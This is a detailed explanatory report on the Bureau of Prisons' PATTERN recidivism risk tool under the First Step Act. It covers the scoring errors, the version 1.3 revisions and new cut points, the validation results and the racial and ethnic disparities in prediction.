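The first edition of the January 2021 review committed the Bureau to reassessing all 14,170 people whose levels differed. The department's corrected edition reduced that number to the 1,745 people affected by the typing errors alone. The National Institute of Justice explained that nobody had yet recommended the provisional version to the Attorney General or obtained approval for it. The Bureau corrected its score sheets and kept the old weights.

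The National Institute of Justice later recounted that the department decided to postpone new weights until it had discussed the method with the Independent Review Committee and other outside parties. The department had hoped to publish the results by mid-2021 but published them in December, when the committee's term had probably ended.

The department had good reasons not to adopt the provisional weights at once. The developers had made their mistakes while working to a tight deadline, and a second rushed version might have had mistakes of its own. The Bureau's researchers also used the spring of 2021 to rebuild the data from better sources, including education records from a system that staff update daily. But by January 2021 the department had a corrected set of weights, which two teams had applied with the same results. It could have offered prisoners some protection in the meantime,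 such as by using the lower of each prisoner's two risk levels.

In January 2021 the department argued that the errors had not deprived anyone of credits, because the pandemic had stopped most programs. But since March 2020 the Bureau had also used risk levels as one factor in deciding whom to send home during the pandemic. In January 2022 it began awarding credits retroactively to December 2018, and by April 5, 2022, it had transferred more than 6,100 people to supervised release or prerelease custody, using risk levels still based on the old weights. The department planned to recalculate everyone's credits in May, which could correct a prisoner's balance but not give back weeks already spent in prison.

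The Department of Justice acknowledged in its *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) that version 1.2-R was "not a viable option for continued use". In the 2023 report, it called the same version a "short-term solution".

### What changed in version 1.3

Hester and Labrecque, joined by the statistician Robert Morris, kept the original method and reran it on the rebuilt data, which covered 150,592 people released from 2009 to 2013. Under version 1.2-R, one serious incident report from the previous month added 12 points to a man's score on the general scale, and a year of good conduct removed 9 of them. Under the new weights in version 1.3, the same report adds 5 points and a year of good conduct removes 3. The maximum deduction for programs rose from 8 points to 12. The errors had overstated the value of staying out of trouble and understated the value of completing programs, which was the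 behavior Congress most wanted to encourage.

The reviewers also found that the developers had kept two items in version 1.2 after the model had dropped them. One, on the general scale, was the time since a man's last serious incident report. In version 1.3, Hester and Labrecque rounded very small weights up to keep those items in the tool. Each step on the incident report item therefore adds a full point to the men's violent score, though the model's estimate was a tenth of a point.

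When the reviewers tried to reproduce the share of prisoners in each level under version 1.2, they found a likely explanation for why the original cut points did not follow their stated rule. Between the first version and version 1.2, the department changed the multiples of the average reoffending rate that supposedly set the cut points, but the share of people in each level stayed about the same. The National Institute of Justice concluded that the shares appeared to have determined the multiples. If so, the department first decided what share of people should be in each level and then described the result as a rule about risk.

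### The new cut points

Garland changed those shares when he adopted version 1.3. He left the violent scales alone and moved the cut points on the general scales, raising the top of the low level from 32 points to 39 for men and from 34 to 38 for women. The department wanted more people to earn and use credits, and it expected the change to narrow racial gaps in who qualified.

The table gives the percentage of people released in fiscal years 2016 and 2017 who were at each level on the general scales. The "before" figures use version 1.3 with the cut points from December 2021.

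| Level | Men before | Men after | Women before | Women after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 16.5 | 10.5 | 36.0 | 30.0 |
| Low | 27.5 | 44.7 | 42.3 | 53.3 |
| Medium | 19.2 | 23.0 | 15.8 | 11.5 |
| High | 36.9 | 21.8 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

The share at minimum or low risk was projected to rise from 44.0 to 55.2 percent for men and from 78.3 to 83.2 percent for women. The minimum level shrank, but that makes little difference to credits. The projections were slightly high. According to the National Institute of Justice, the new cut points put 52.0 percent of men and 81.2 percent of women released in fiscal 2019 in the lower two levels. The share who qualify in practice is smaller still, because the violent scale also counts.

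The change also raised the share of men in the lower two levels who had reoffended within three years, from about 23 percent to 28 percent. That implies a rate of about 49 percent among the men who moved from medium to low, roughly the average for all men leaving federal prison. The Department of Justice considered the result consistent with public safety and cited the unchanged violent scale as a check. Its report gave the violent reoffending rate for men at the low level on that scale as 9.2 percent in a table and 9.6 percent in the text. According to WABE's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias in deciding who's released*, Melissa Hamilton, a law professor who studies risk tools, told NPR that the report contained assorted math errors.

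The new weights and cut points took effect on the same day, so it is easy to credit the corrected weights with gains that came from the policy change to the cut points. The overall risk levels of the 39-year-old man in the worked example show the difference between the two effects.

| Version and cut points | At first | After a program and a clean year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2-R | High | Medium |
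| 1.3, December 2021 cut points | Medium | Medium |
| 1.3, April 2022 cut points | Medium | Low |

Correcting the weights alone would have lowered his first rating but left him at medium risk after his good year. He reaches low risk, and earns credits at the faster rate, only because the Attorney General changed the cutoff for that category.

### A duty to review without a date for repair

The annual review requirement was the only part of the law that brought in people who had not built the tool, gave the department a reason to show them the code, and made it publish the review. Without that requirement, the Bureau might still be using the old weights, since the accuracy figures looked good and prisoners could not check the regression behind their scores.

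The duty to revise the tool is much weaker. The revision clause in FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 3631* leaves changes to the Attorney General's judgment and sets no deadline. The department could therefore publish a list of errors in January 2021 and use the faulty weights until May 2022 without violating the wording of this clause.

Congress did not explain why the list of review topics omits whether the tool in use is the one the Attorney General approved, but the drafting suggests a reason. The House committee's bill of May 2018 already contained the same clause, before there was a tool to review. The only revisions the clause singles out are those that reduce disparities, a task with no obvious end. The drafters seem to have pictured gradual improvement of a working system, which would explain the omission.

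Congress could have set different rules for errors and improvements. A fixed deadline for every revision would have been a poor remedy, given the effect of the 210-day deadline on the first version. But for an error that changes risk levels, the law could have required the department to set a repair date, publish its reasons for any delay, and give each affected prisoner the more favorable level until the repair. In November 2020, the requirement to give the more favorable level would have moved 2,893 people from medium to low risk.

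## What the validation studies found

After correcting the errors, the department could return to the yearly test that Congress had ordered. It has published three tests of version 1.3, in December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024, each covering people released more recently. Hester and Labrecque, who had rebuilt the points, also ran these tests, using data from the Bureau's research office. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) reports the same kind of test in an academic journal, but Labrecque and Hester had rebuilt the tool. The tests also compare racial and ethnic groups, which the next section covers.

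### How the yearly test works

Each test checks who reoffended among the people who left federal prison in one or more fiscal years. The August 2024 test, by the National Institute of Justice, covers people who left in fiscal year 2019 (October 1, 2018 to September 30, 2019). The researchers left out anyone with an active detainer (a request from another authority to take custody of the person on release) and anyone known to have died within three years of release. They also dropped 2,424 people whose first classification predated the current version of BRAVO. That left 40,293 people, 35,136 of them men.

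None of these people had a PATTERN score when they left prison, so the researchers used prison records to calculate the scores version 1.3 would have given each person at their first BRAVO classification and at their last one before release. They then looked for new arrests and returns to federal prison within one, two and three years. Among the men, 28.5 percent had a new arrest or had returned to federal prison within one year, 39.8 percent within two and 46.8 percent within three. Among the women, 31.4 percent had done so within three years. Over the same three years, 18.9 percent of the men and 5.5 percent of the women had a new arrest for violence.

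By scoring people after the fact, the department could test version 1.3 before anyone had used it, rather than wait for prisoners to receive scores, leave prison and spend three years outside.

### How well the scores rank people

The AUCs for people released in fiscal 2019 ranged from 0.745 to 0.776 at the last assessment, across the four scales and three follow-up periods. The researchers count an AUC of 0.714 or more as strong, a convention among statisticians.

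The table gives the three-year AUCs at the last assessment for every group tested on version 1.3. The figures for 2014 to 2017 come from the National Institute of Justice report of December 2021, and those for 2018 come from the institute's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023).

| Fiscal year of release | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
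| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 and 2015 | 0.784 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.750 |
| 2016 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.768 | 0.749 |
| 2017 | 0.789 | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| 2018 | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.779 | 0.767 |
| 2019 | 0.775 | 0.770 | 0.776 | 0.745 |

The results are stable, except that the figure for the men's general scale has fallen slightly since 2016. The 95 percent confidence intervals for 2016 and 2019, which show how far chance might move each figure, do not overlap, so the decline is probably real. At the first assessment, the figure fell more steeply and without interruption, from 0.763 for the 2014 and 2015 releases to 0.739 for 2019.

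Part of the reason may be the BRAVO rule, which mostly limits the sample to people who entered prison after September 2006. Someone released in 2014 could have served about eight years, and someone released in 2019 about thirteen, so the first scores in later groups can be much older. That would not explain the slight drop in AUC at the last assessment. The points, which are based on people released between 2009 and 2013, may also be slowly going out of date. The AUCs are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

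The figures on the women's violent scale fluctuate because so few women have a new arrest for violence (285 in the 2019 group).

The AUC range of 0.745 to 0.776 also slightly overstates how well the tool performs in practice. It is based on the last score before release, but prisoners earn credits from the start of their sentence at a rate that depends on earlier scores. It also includes people whose offenses bar them from the extra credits. Among the 20,106 men who could earn them, the AUC at the last assessment was 0.769 on the general scale and 0.752 on the violent scale.

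### How often the risk levels are wrong

Because an AUC does not reflect the cut points between risk levels, the National Institute of Justice also publishes reoffending rates by level. For each level, the table shows the percentage of people released in fiscal 2019 who reoffended within three years. The general columns group people by their level on the general scales, and the violent columns by their level on the violent scales.

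| Level | Men, any reoffending | Women, any reoffending | Men, violent | Women, violent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 9.6 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Low | 31.4 | 33.7 | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Medium | 58.9 | 55.8 | 21.1 | 17.1 |
| High | 77.5 | 69.7 | 38.7 | 21.4 |

Reoffending rises with each risk level, so the levels do help distinguish men who are more likely to reoffend. But the labels can mislead. Nearly a third of "low-risk" men reoffended, which is low only compared with the average of 46.8 percent. The rates for men released a year earlier were similar, at 10.5, 32.7, 61.2 and 79.6 percent.

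Credits mostly depend on the cutoff between low and medium risk, so errors there matter most. In the next table, a medium or high rating counts as a prediction that the person will reoffend.

| Scale | Share of people at medium or high who reoffended | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men, general | 68% | 29% | 30% |
| Men, violent | 32% | 38% | 22% |
| Women, general | 61% | 11% | 64% |
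| Women, violent | 18% | 7% | 76% |

The men's general scale makes the two kinds of error in nearly equal numbers. Counts published by the National Institute of Justice add up to 5,393 men rated medium or high risk who did not reoffend and 4,963 rated minimum or low risk who did.

The violent scales make weak positive predictions. Of the 16,018 men rated medium or high on the violent scale, 10,849 had no arrest for violence within three years. This is partly because fewer than one man in five had such an arrest, and at that rate even a scale that ranks people fairly well will flag many who are not arrested for violence. The low rate also makes the scale's negative predictions look better than they are. Of the men at the lower two levels, 92 percent had no arrest for violence, compared with 81 percent of all the men.

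The violent scale has also come to matter more. It alone moved 1.1 percent of men released in 2014 and 2015 from the lower two levels to the upper two, compared with 4.5 percent (1,597 men) of those released in 2019. The likely cause is Garland's April 2022 change to the general scales, since more men now have a low general score and their level depends on the violent one.

There is a case for keeping the violent scale as it is. Men it rates as high risk are about twice as likely as the average released man to be arrested for violence after release, and a missed violent offender can do far more harm than a missed shoplifter.

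For women, the scales err in the opposite direction. The general scale rated 1,031 of the 1,617 women who reoffended as minimum or low risk, and the violent scale did the same for 216 of 285. The general scale's AUC is almost identical for women and men, at 0.776 and 0.775. The difference in errors comes from the cut points, which rest on the same average rates for both sexes and so put fewer than one in five women above low risk on the general scale. This favors the women, since only 11 percent of those who did not reoffend were rated above low risk, but it shifts the burden of errors to the public.

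The high level on the women's violent scale has too few women to judge. Of the 56 women at that level who were released in 2019, 12 (21 percent) had a new arrest for violence, compared with 37 percent of those released the year before.

### Scores that change in prison

Congress wanted prisoners to be able to lower their classification. The validation studies examine this by testing dynamic validity, which is whether scores change during a sentence and whether the changes help predict reoffending. The National Institute of Justice compared first and last scores for the 29,954 men and 4,139 women released in fiscal 2019 who had at least two assessments.

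Men's general scores fell by 7.5 points on average and women's by 7.7. Among men, 30.5 percent dropped to a lower level on the general scale, 66.5 percent stayed at the same level and 3.0 percent rose.

One worry about PATTERN is that scores fall mainly because prisoners get older. The researchers found that the age item accounted for 2.4 points, or 32 percent, of the 7.5-point drop on the men's general scale. Its share was 47 percent on the men's violent scale, 17 percent on the women's general scale and 7 percent on the women's violent scale.

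These figures probably understate how much of the drop comes from the passage of time, because age is not the only item that improves with time. The scores for past violence and escapes also fall as years pass since the last act. On the men's general scale, a minor escape attempt adds 9 points for the first five years, 6 points for the next five and 3 points after that. The department classes both items as dynamic, but a prisoner can lower these scores only by going years without another act.

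The changes do help to predict reoffending:

| Change in general risk level | Men who reoffended within three years | Women who reoffended within three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fell | 35.5% | 22.7% |
| Stayed the same | 47.4% | 29.1% |
| Rose | 64.8% | 55.9% |

These groups started at different risk levels, since a man who enters at high risk cannot move up and one who enters at minimum cannot move down. The researchers therefore ran a regression that held the first score constant. Each point a man gained between his first and last assessments was associated with 6 percent higher odds of reoffending. On that estimate, if a man whose score did not change had a 47 percent chance of reoffending, a man with the same first score who lost the average 7.5 points would have a chance of about 36 percent. This is a good reason to reassess people and use the latest score.

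The regression does not show that programs caused the improvement. Older people reoffend less whether or not they take classes, so aging explains part of the drop. Prisoners who sign up for programs, finish them and avoid infractions may already have decided to change, and they might have done just as well without a class. People with long sentences also have more chances to complete programs and are older when they leave prison. The regression held only the first score constant, so it cannot separate any of these influences from the effect of a program.

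The points for programs have the same weakness. A man who completes 11 or more programs loses 12 points because men released between 2009 and 2013 who had completed that many reoffended less. The model cannot separate any effect of the programs from the possibility that the men who completed them were already less likely to reoffend.

The distinction does not affect prediction as long as the same kinds of people keep joining programs. But the First Step Act changed who has a reason to join. If prisoners now complete programs mainly to lower their scores, and the programs do little, completing one will be a weaker sign of low risk than it used to be, and PATTERN will become less accurate. If the programs work, the lower scores will reflect lower risk. Finding out whether they work would require comparing people who completed a program with similar people who wanted a place but did not get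 one, ideally because places were assigned by lottery. The Bureau could run lotteries wherever a program has a waiting list. By September 2025, according to GAO, it had finished evaluating two of its 48 programs.

### The tool tested and the tool in use

Everyone in the three tests left prison before PATTERN affected any decision. The last one left on September 30, 2019, nearly four months before staff began scoring. The tests therefore measure how well the points would have predicted reoffending among people who had no reason to care about them. They cannot show whether the tool stays accurate once prisoners respond to it, or how people do when credits get them released earlier.

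The National Institute of Justice acknowledged this in August 2024, when it announced that the next report would cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020, the first group to include people with actual scores. It also warned that the pandemic and the unrest of summer 2020 might have changed how police made arrests, which would make the results harder to interpret. That problem already affects the published tests. The three-year follow-up for people released in 2019 ran as late as September 2022, so some of them may have kept offending but avoided arrest because police were making fewer arrests.

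The assessment schedule also differs. The researchers could score people only at their BRAVO classifications, which took place on arrival, seven months later and then every 12 months, while the Bureau's current policy calls for more frequent reassessment. A "last" score in the tests could be almost a year old on the day of release, so in this respect the tool in use may predict better than the tests suggest. But software calculated every score in the tests, so the results leave out the mistakes staff made when they scored by hand, and no published AUC measures how well the tool predicted during that period.

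PATTERN takes points off for being enrolled in classes toward a high school equivalency certificate. The researchers who developed and tested version 1.3 counted people as enrolled only if they had started, but the Bureau also counts people who are on the waiting list for a class it has assigned them to. Hester and Labrecque found this mismatch when they checked the Bureau's software, and the National Institute of Justice reported it in March 2023. It would have affected 3,181 men and 366 women among people released in fiscal 2018.

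Enrollment lowers a man's score on the general scale by one point and a woman's by three, and the Bureau gives the same reduction to prisoners on the waiting list. This moves a man on the list from medium to low risk if his validated score is 40, and a woman if hers is 39, 40 or 41. The rule favors prisoners and is arguably fairer, since they cannot control when a place opens. But the points are based on people who were actually in class, so there is no evidence that being on a waiting list predicts less reoffending.

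The mismatch probably has a tiny effect on overall accuracy, but it is more interesting as a sign of how the department handles such findings. The Bureau was still using its own rule when the August 2024 report came out, 17 months after the first mention of the mismatch. The department could have resolved it without a new set of points, either by changing the software or by testing the Bureau's version.

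### When the reports came out

Despite the annual duty, the reports on PATTERN have come out further and further apart.

| Published | People tested | End of three-year follow-up | Months since the previous report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2021 | None, because of the scoring errors | – | – |
| December 2021 | Released in fiscal 2014 to 2017 | September 2020 | 11 |
| March 2023 | Released in fiscal 2018 | September 2021 | 15 |
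| August 2024 | Released in fiscal 2019 | September 2022 | 17 |

The National Institute of Justice had promised the March 2023 report for late 2022. The years in the titles (2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023) make the series look more regular than it is.

No later report on PATTERN seems to exist. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA*, a web page that lists the department's publications under the Act, showed none in a copy from January 18, 2026, and web and news searches in early December 2026 found none, a gap of about 28 months. The only newer validation on the Bureau's list, from September 2024, covers SPARC-13, the needs assessment. According to GAO, it was the first validation of that instrument, and it found that some of the initial assessments did not measure the needs they were meant to.

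In the same January 2026 audit, GAO concluded that the department had validated PATTERN annually, as the Act requires, but named the August 2024 report as the most recent. The dates do not support that conclusion, because the department published no PATTERN validation in 2022 or 2025. If GAO counted by the years in the reports' titles, 2024 and 2025 still had no validation.

The data for new tests should be available. People released in fiscal 2020 reached the end of their three-year follow-up in September 2023, and those released in fiscal 2021 did so a year later. The August 2024 report came out about 23 months after its follow-up ended. At that pace, the department would have published the report on 2020 releases around August 2025 and the one on 2021 releases around August 2026. Those reports would begin to show how PATTERN performs on people it has scored.

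A three-year follow-up makes some delay unavoidable, but the results suggest that an earlier check could shorten it. For people released in 2019, the AUC on the men's general scale was 0.750 after one year and 0.775 after three, and on the violent scale it was 0.767 and 0.770. A one-year check would have shown slightly lower accuracy and could have come out two years sooner. Congress could have required one, and could also have required each test to include people the Bureau had scored with the current version.

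## Racial and ethnic disparities in the scores

The three tests of version 1.3 also compare the five racial and ethnic groups in the Bureau's records: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American. PATTERN shows both differential impact (the groups fall into the risk levels in different proportions) and differential prediction (people with the same score reoffend at different rates). Native American men, for example, are the group most likely to be rated medium or high risk, yet PATTERN underestimates how often they reoffend. Except where noted, the figures below come from the National Institute of Justice's August 2024 review, or from counts in its appendix, and describe the last scores of people who left prison in fiscal 2019.

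### Who ends up at medium or high risk

On the general scale, 59.1 percent of Black men and 38.0 percent of white men scored as medium or high risk. The table shows these shares, rounded, next to the share of each group that reoffended within three years.

| Group | Men at medium or high | Men who reoffended | Women at medium or high | Women who reoffended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 38 | 43 | 20 | 34 |
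| Black | 59 | 50 | 21 | 27 |
| Hispanic | 39 | 42 | 15 | 28 |
| Asian | 26 | 28 | 11 | 17 |
| Native American | 65 | 72 | 25 | 55 |

The gap between Black and white men is 21 points in risk level but only 7 points in reoffending. Among women the order reverses: Black women reoffended less often than white women but were slightly more likely to be at medium or high risk. (The review's text gives much lower shares for women, such as 5.4 percent for white women, but those figures belong to the violent scale.)

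Black men averaged 42.8 points on the general scale and white men 29.8. Multiplying the share of men in each category by that category's points shows that most of the 13-point difference comes from static items. Criminal history accounts for 6.6 points and age for 4.1. Only 12 percent of Black men were in the lowest criminal history band, compared with 33 percent of white men, and 21 percent of Black men were under 30, compared with 10 percent of white men. A current violent offense and a history of violence each add about 0.8 points to the gap. Black men had completed a few more programs, which slightly narrows the gap.

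Those people left prison before staff used PATTERN. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026) reports the actual risk levels of 141,209 people in federal prison at the end of 2024. The share classified as medium or high risk was 59 percent for Black prisoners, 58 percent for American Indian or Alaska Native prisoners, 35 percent for white prisoners, and 23 percent for Asian, Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander prisoners.

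The National Institute of Justice argues that racial and ethnic gaps in the scores may reflect real differences in reoffending. This argument is somewhat persuasive for men but not for Black women, who reoffended at a lower rate than white women.

### Reoffending at the same score

Congress asked for a comparison of reoffending "among similarly classified prisoners", which most literally means comparing prisoners at the same risk level. The table shows the percentage of men at each general risk level who reoffended within three years.

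| Level | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 12 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Low | 32 | 30 | 31 | 20 | 56 |
| Medium | 63 | 55 | 58 | 53 | 78 |
| High | 80 | 76 | 76 | 80 | 87 |

At every risk level, Black men reoffended less often than white men. Native American men labeled low risk reoffended about as often as Black men labeled medium risk. The Native American figure for the minimum level is based on only 34 men.

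Each risk level covers a wide range of scores, though, and two groups at the same level can have different scores within that range. The institute's researchers therefore compared people with the same score, using four logistic regressions for each scale. Logistic regression estimates how a factor changes the odds of an outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not).

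Model 1 contains only race and ethnicity, with white people as the comparison group, so it measures the raw differences in reoffending. Model 2 contains only the PATTERN score and tests whether the score predicts reoffending by itself. Model 3 contains both. If the score captured all the group differences in reoffending, race would add nothing, so any remaining effect of race is differential prediction. Model 4 also lets the effect of race vary with the score, in case a scale is fair at low scores but unfair at high ones. Statisticians call such models nested because the larger ones contain the terms of the smaller ones.

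Among men who left prison in 2014 and 2015, Black men's odds of reoffending were 85 percent higher than white men's in Model 1 of the National Institute of Justice's December 2021 review. In Model 3 they were 2 percent lower, a difference that could be due to chance, so the score accounted for essentially the whole gap. Native American men's odds were 3.86 times those of white men in Model 1 and still 2.08 times in Model 3, so the score accounted for only part of that gap.

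Odds are hard to interpret, so the researchers converted them into percentage points. For each person in the data, the model makes two predictions of the chance of reoffending, one as if the person were white and one as if the person were, for example, Black, while keeping the score the same. The average marginal effect is the average difference between the two predictions. The next table gives the Model 3 results for 2019. A negative number means that the group reoffended less often than white people with the same score, so the scale overpredicts its risk. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

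| Group | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | −6.6 | +4.9 | −7.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | +1.3 | −4.4 | +0.9* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −2.1* | −9.9* | −3.3* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +1.4* | +11.1 | +2.2* |

Model 4 changed little because most of the extra terms were too small to distinguish from chance. But the averages understate the gap at middle scores, where it matters most, because they include people with very low and very high scores. Almost nobody with a very low score reoffends and almost everybody with a very high score does, so rates at those scores cannot differ much between racial groups. In the 2019 data, Black men's odds of reoffending were 0.71 times those of white men with the same score. At a score where half of white men reoffend, this implies that about 42 percent of Black men do. The December 2021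 review found the same pattern for women. It overpredicted reoffending by Black women by about 6 points on average, but by about 10 at the cutoff between low and medium risk.

Each point on PATTERN's general scale for men raises the odds of reoffending by about 6 percent, so the overprediction for Black men equals roughly six points. The 39-year-old man in the earlier example began with a general score of 44, which is medium risk. If he is Black, his chance of any new arrest is about the same as that of a white man who scores 38, which is low risk.

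On the violent scale, the error is about five points in the opposite direction. His score of 27 would correspond to about 32 for a white man, the lowest score in the high level. Because his overall level is the higher of the two, correcting both scales would move him from medium to high.

The general scale's overprediction therefore harms Black men less than it first appears to. It can change a man's access to the faster credit rate only if his violent score is low enough. Of the 35,136 men of all races in the 2019 group, 2,445 were above low risk only on the general scale, so correcting that scale could have moved at most 2,445 men into the lower two levels. The reviews test each scale separately, so they do not show how many Black men would gain or lose if the department corrected both.

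### A gap that grew from one group to the next

The next table shows the comparison for all five groups of releases that the institute has tested on version 1.3. The first two columns of figures give the differential prediction for Black men and women on the general scales, in percentage points. The last two give the percentage of Black and white men who reoffended within three years.

| Fiscal year of release | Black men | Black women | Black men who reoffended | White men who reoffended |
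| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 and 2015 | −0.5* | −5.8 | 55.4 | 40.2 |
| 2016 | −2.1 | −7.1 | 52.8 | 40.9 |
| 2017 | −3.0 | −6.4 | 54.5 | 43.1 |
| 2018 | −5.0 | −6.9 | 53.5 | 44.5 |
| 2019 | −6.6 | −7.9 | 50.0 | 43.2 |

For Black men, the overprediction rose from almost nothing to nearly 7 points. The department's use of PATTERN did not cause this, because everyone in the table left prison before staff began scoring. Rebuilding the tool did not cause it either, since the researchers found a similar pattern when they ran the same analysis on the original data for version 1.2.

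The last two columns suggest an explanation. Black men's rate of reoffending was 15 percentage points above white men's in the earliest group and 7 percentage points above in the latest, but the difference in average general scores was 13 points for both the 2018 and 2019 releases. PATTERN's points reflect the relationship between prison records and arrests among people who left prison between 2009 and 2013, and that relationship has since changed. Because the regressions measure only the difference between groups, part of the "overprediction" for Black men comes from white men reoffending more than they used to.

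In its March 2023 review, the National Institute of Justice acknowledged that changes in arrest rates over time might influence the results, but said a time trend could not fully explain the overprediction for Black women, which was already present in the data used to develop the tool. The problem for Black men is newer and appears to come from outdated point values, so there are at least two separate problems.

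The March 2023 review also includes results after shorter periods. Among men who left prison in 2018, the overprediction for Black men was 6.9 points after one year and 5.0 after three. A one-year check would have found the gap sooner, when it was larger.

### Why the error rates cannot all match

In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in Broward County, Florida, was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to be labeled high-risk. Other researchers replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. According to the December 2021 review, statisticians then proved that both claims could be true, because a tool generally cannot satisfy every definition of fairness when groups reoffend at different rates.

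The conflict follows from the relationship between four quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of a group who reoffend. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people rated medium or high risk who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend. The tool places a share (1 − FNR) of them at medium or high risk, which gives pN × (1 − FNR) true positives. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, by the definition of PPV. Dividing the number of false positives by the number of people who did not reoffend, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

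FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For Black men on the general scale, p is 0.50, PPV is 0.66 and FNR is 0.23. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.34/0.66 × 0.77, or about 0.40. The published figure is 0.41, and the difference is due to rounding. The same formula gives 0.19 for white men, which matches the published figure.

If two groups have different values of p, they cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR unless the tool produces no false positives or no true positives. A legislature that wants equal treatment has to choose which of these to equalize. The First Step Act's wording seems to favor differential prediction, and the institute has also prioritized it.

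The theorem excuses less of PATTERN's gap than one might think, however. The table gives the published rates for men on the general scale.

| Group | PPV | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Black | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Hispanic | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Asian | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Native American | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

If the scale had the same PPV and FNR for Black men as for white men, the false positive rate for Black men would be about 25 percent, compared with 19 percent for white men. The difference in base rates therefore explains only about 6 points of the 22-point gap. The rest arises because a medium or high label is less often right for Black men, and because the scale misses a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Any single cutoff will produce some of this difference when one group has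 higher scores, so the institute cautions that false positive rates often reveal more about the populations than about bias. The scale also ranks Black men less accurately, with an AUC of 0.753 compared with 0.799 for white men.

### Arrests as the yardstick

All of these comparisons count a new arrest as reoffending, and critics object that arrests reflect any bias in policing. At two Justice Department sessions in September 2022, outside experts and advocates urged the department to consider a narrower definition of reoffending, such as conviction.

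The National Institute of Justice accepts that both the outcome and the risk factors, including criminal history, may be biased. It argues, however, that it is often difficult or impossible to tell whether a difference between groups is genuine or comes from biased data, and that some differences might remain even if the data were unbiased.

That is a fair answer to anyone who treats every disparity as bias, but it does not make the regressions reliable, because they use the same arrests. If one in ten of Black men's rearrests would not have happened to white men who behaved the same way, Black men's true rate of reoffending would be 45 percent instead of 50, and the average overprediction would be about 12 points instead of 7.

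Similar bias could fully explain the 4.9-point underprediction on the violent scale if one in five of Black men's arrests for violence came from unequal policing. A bias that large seems less likely for violence, where police more often act on a victim's report than on their own initiative, but nobody can settle the question with arrest data alone.

Missing records are the suspected problem for Native Americans. According to the December 2021 review, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest information to the national system until recently. Incomplete criminal histories would lower people's scores and make the tool underpredict. Federal courts also handle serious crimes on tribal land that would go to state courts elsewhere, so Native Americans in federal prison may resemble state prisoners more than they resemble other federal prisoners. If missing records are the main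 cause, the gap should shrink as reporting improves. For men, it has ranged from 11 to 15 points, with no steady decline.

### Options for reducing the disparities

The department already used the simplest option in April 2022, when it raised the general scales' cut points for everyone. Under the old cut points, 69 percent of Black men and 45 percent of white men released in 2017 would have been rated medium or high risk. Under the new cut points, the shares for men released in 2019 were 59 and 38 percent. The gap fell from 25 points to 21, though differences between the 2017 and 2019 releases may explain part of the change.

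The false positive rate fell from 50 to 41 percent for Black men and from 24 to 19 percent for white men, so Black men who did not reoffend were still about twice as likely to be rated above low risk. But the share of reoffenders rated low risk rose from 14 to 23 percent among Black men and from 28 to 37 percent among white men. Moving a cut point cannot affect differential prediction, because the regressions use scores, not risk levels. The department acknowledged this when it made the change.

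Separate scales or cut points for each group would address differential prediction most directly. PATTERN already has separate scales for men and women for a similar reason, and the institute expects that race-specific scales would be more accurate. The obstacle is the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Courts generally uphold a government rule that classifies people by race only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and they apply a less demanding test to distinctions by sex. The institute quotes legal scholars who consider race-based risk scores hard but not impossible to defend in court.

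Even if a court allowed scores to be adjusted to equalize predictions, the results might be hard to accept. Based on the 2019 figures, the adjustment would take about six points off Black men's general scores and add about five to their violent scores. It would add more than 11 points to Native American men's general scores, possibly compensating for records that the government failed to collect.

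Dropping or reweighting items avoids classifying prisoners by race when staff score them. In January 2020 the department removed two items that might carry racial bias, but differential prediction remained in version 1.2. The institute's researchers later tested a more systematic method. They fitted regressions that let each item's effect differ by race, found the item that contributed most to the differences, adjusted its points, and repeated the process with the remaining items.

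The method reduced bias in some comparisons, but the researchers concluded that it was not viable for five groups. Any change that lowers scores for an overpredicted group can worsen underprediction for another. For example, on the men's violent scale, white and Hispanic predictions were about equal while Black reoffending was underpredicted, so a change that improved one comparison could worsen the other. Removing criminal history would greatly reduce differential impact, since it accounts for half of the difference in average scores between Black and white men. But it carries the most points on the general scales, so removing it would probably reduce accuracy considerably.

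The trend for Black men is a good reason to fit the points to newer data, because the overprediction was near zero among the releases closest in time to the data behind the points. Refitting is also race-neutral. The experts whom the institute consulted in 2022 suggested, among other things, changing which releases the researchers use to build and test the tool. Newer data would probably not fix the older gap for Black women or the underprediction for Native Americans. They would also include the pandemic's unusual arrest patterns, so a hasty refit could build a temporary change into the points. The institute announced in March 2023 that it was pursuing new models, and it added the statistician Greg Ridgeway to its team that year. In August 2024 it was still exploring methods.

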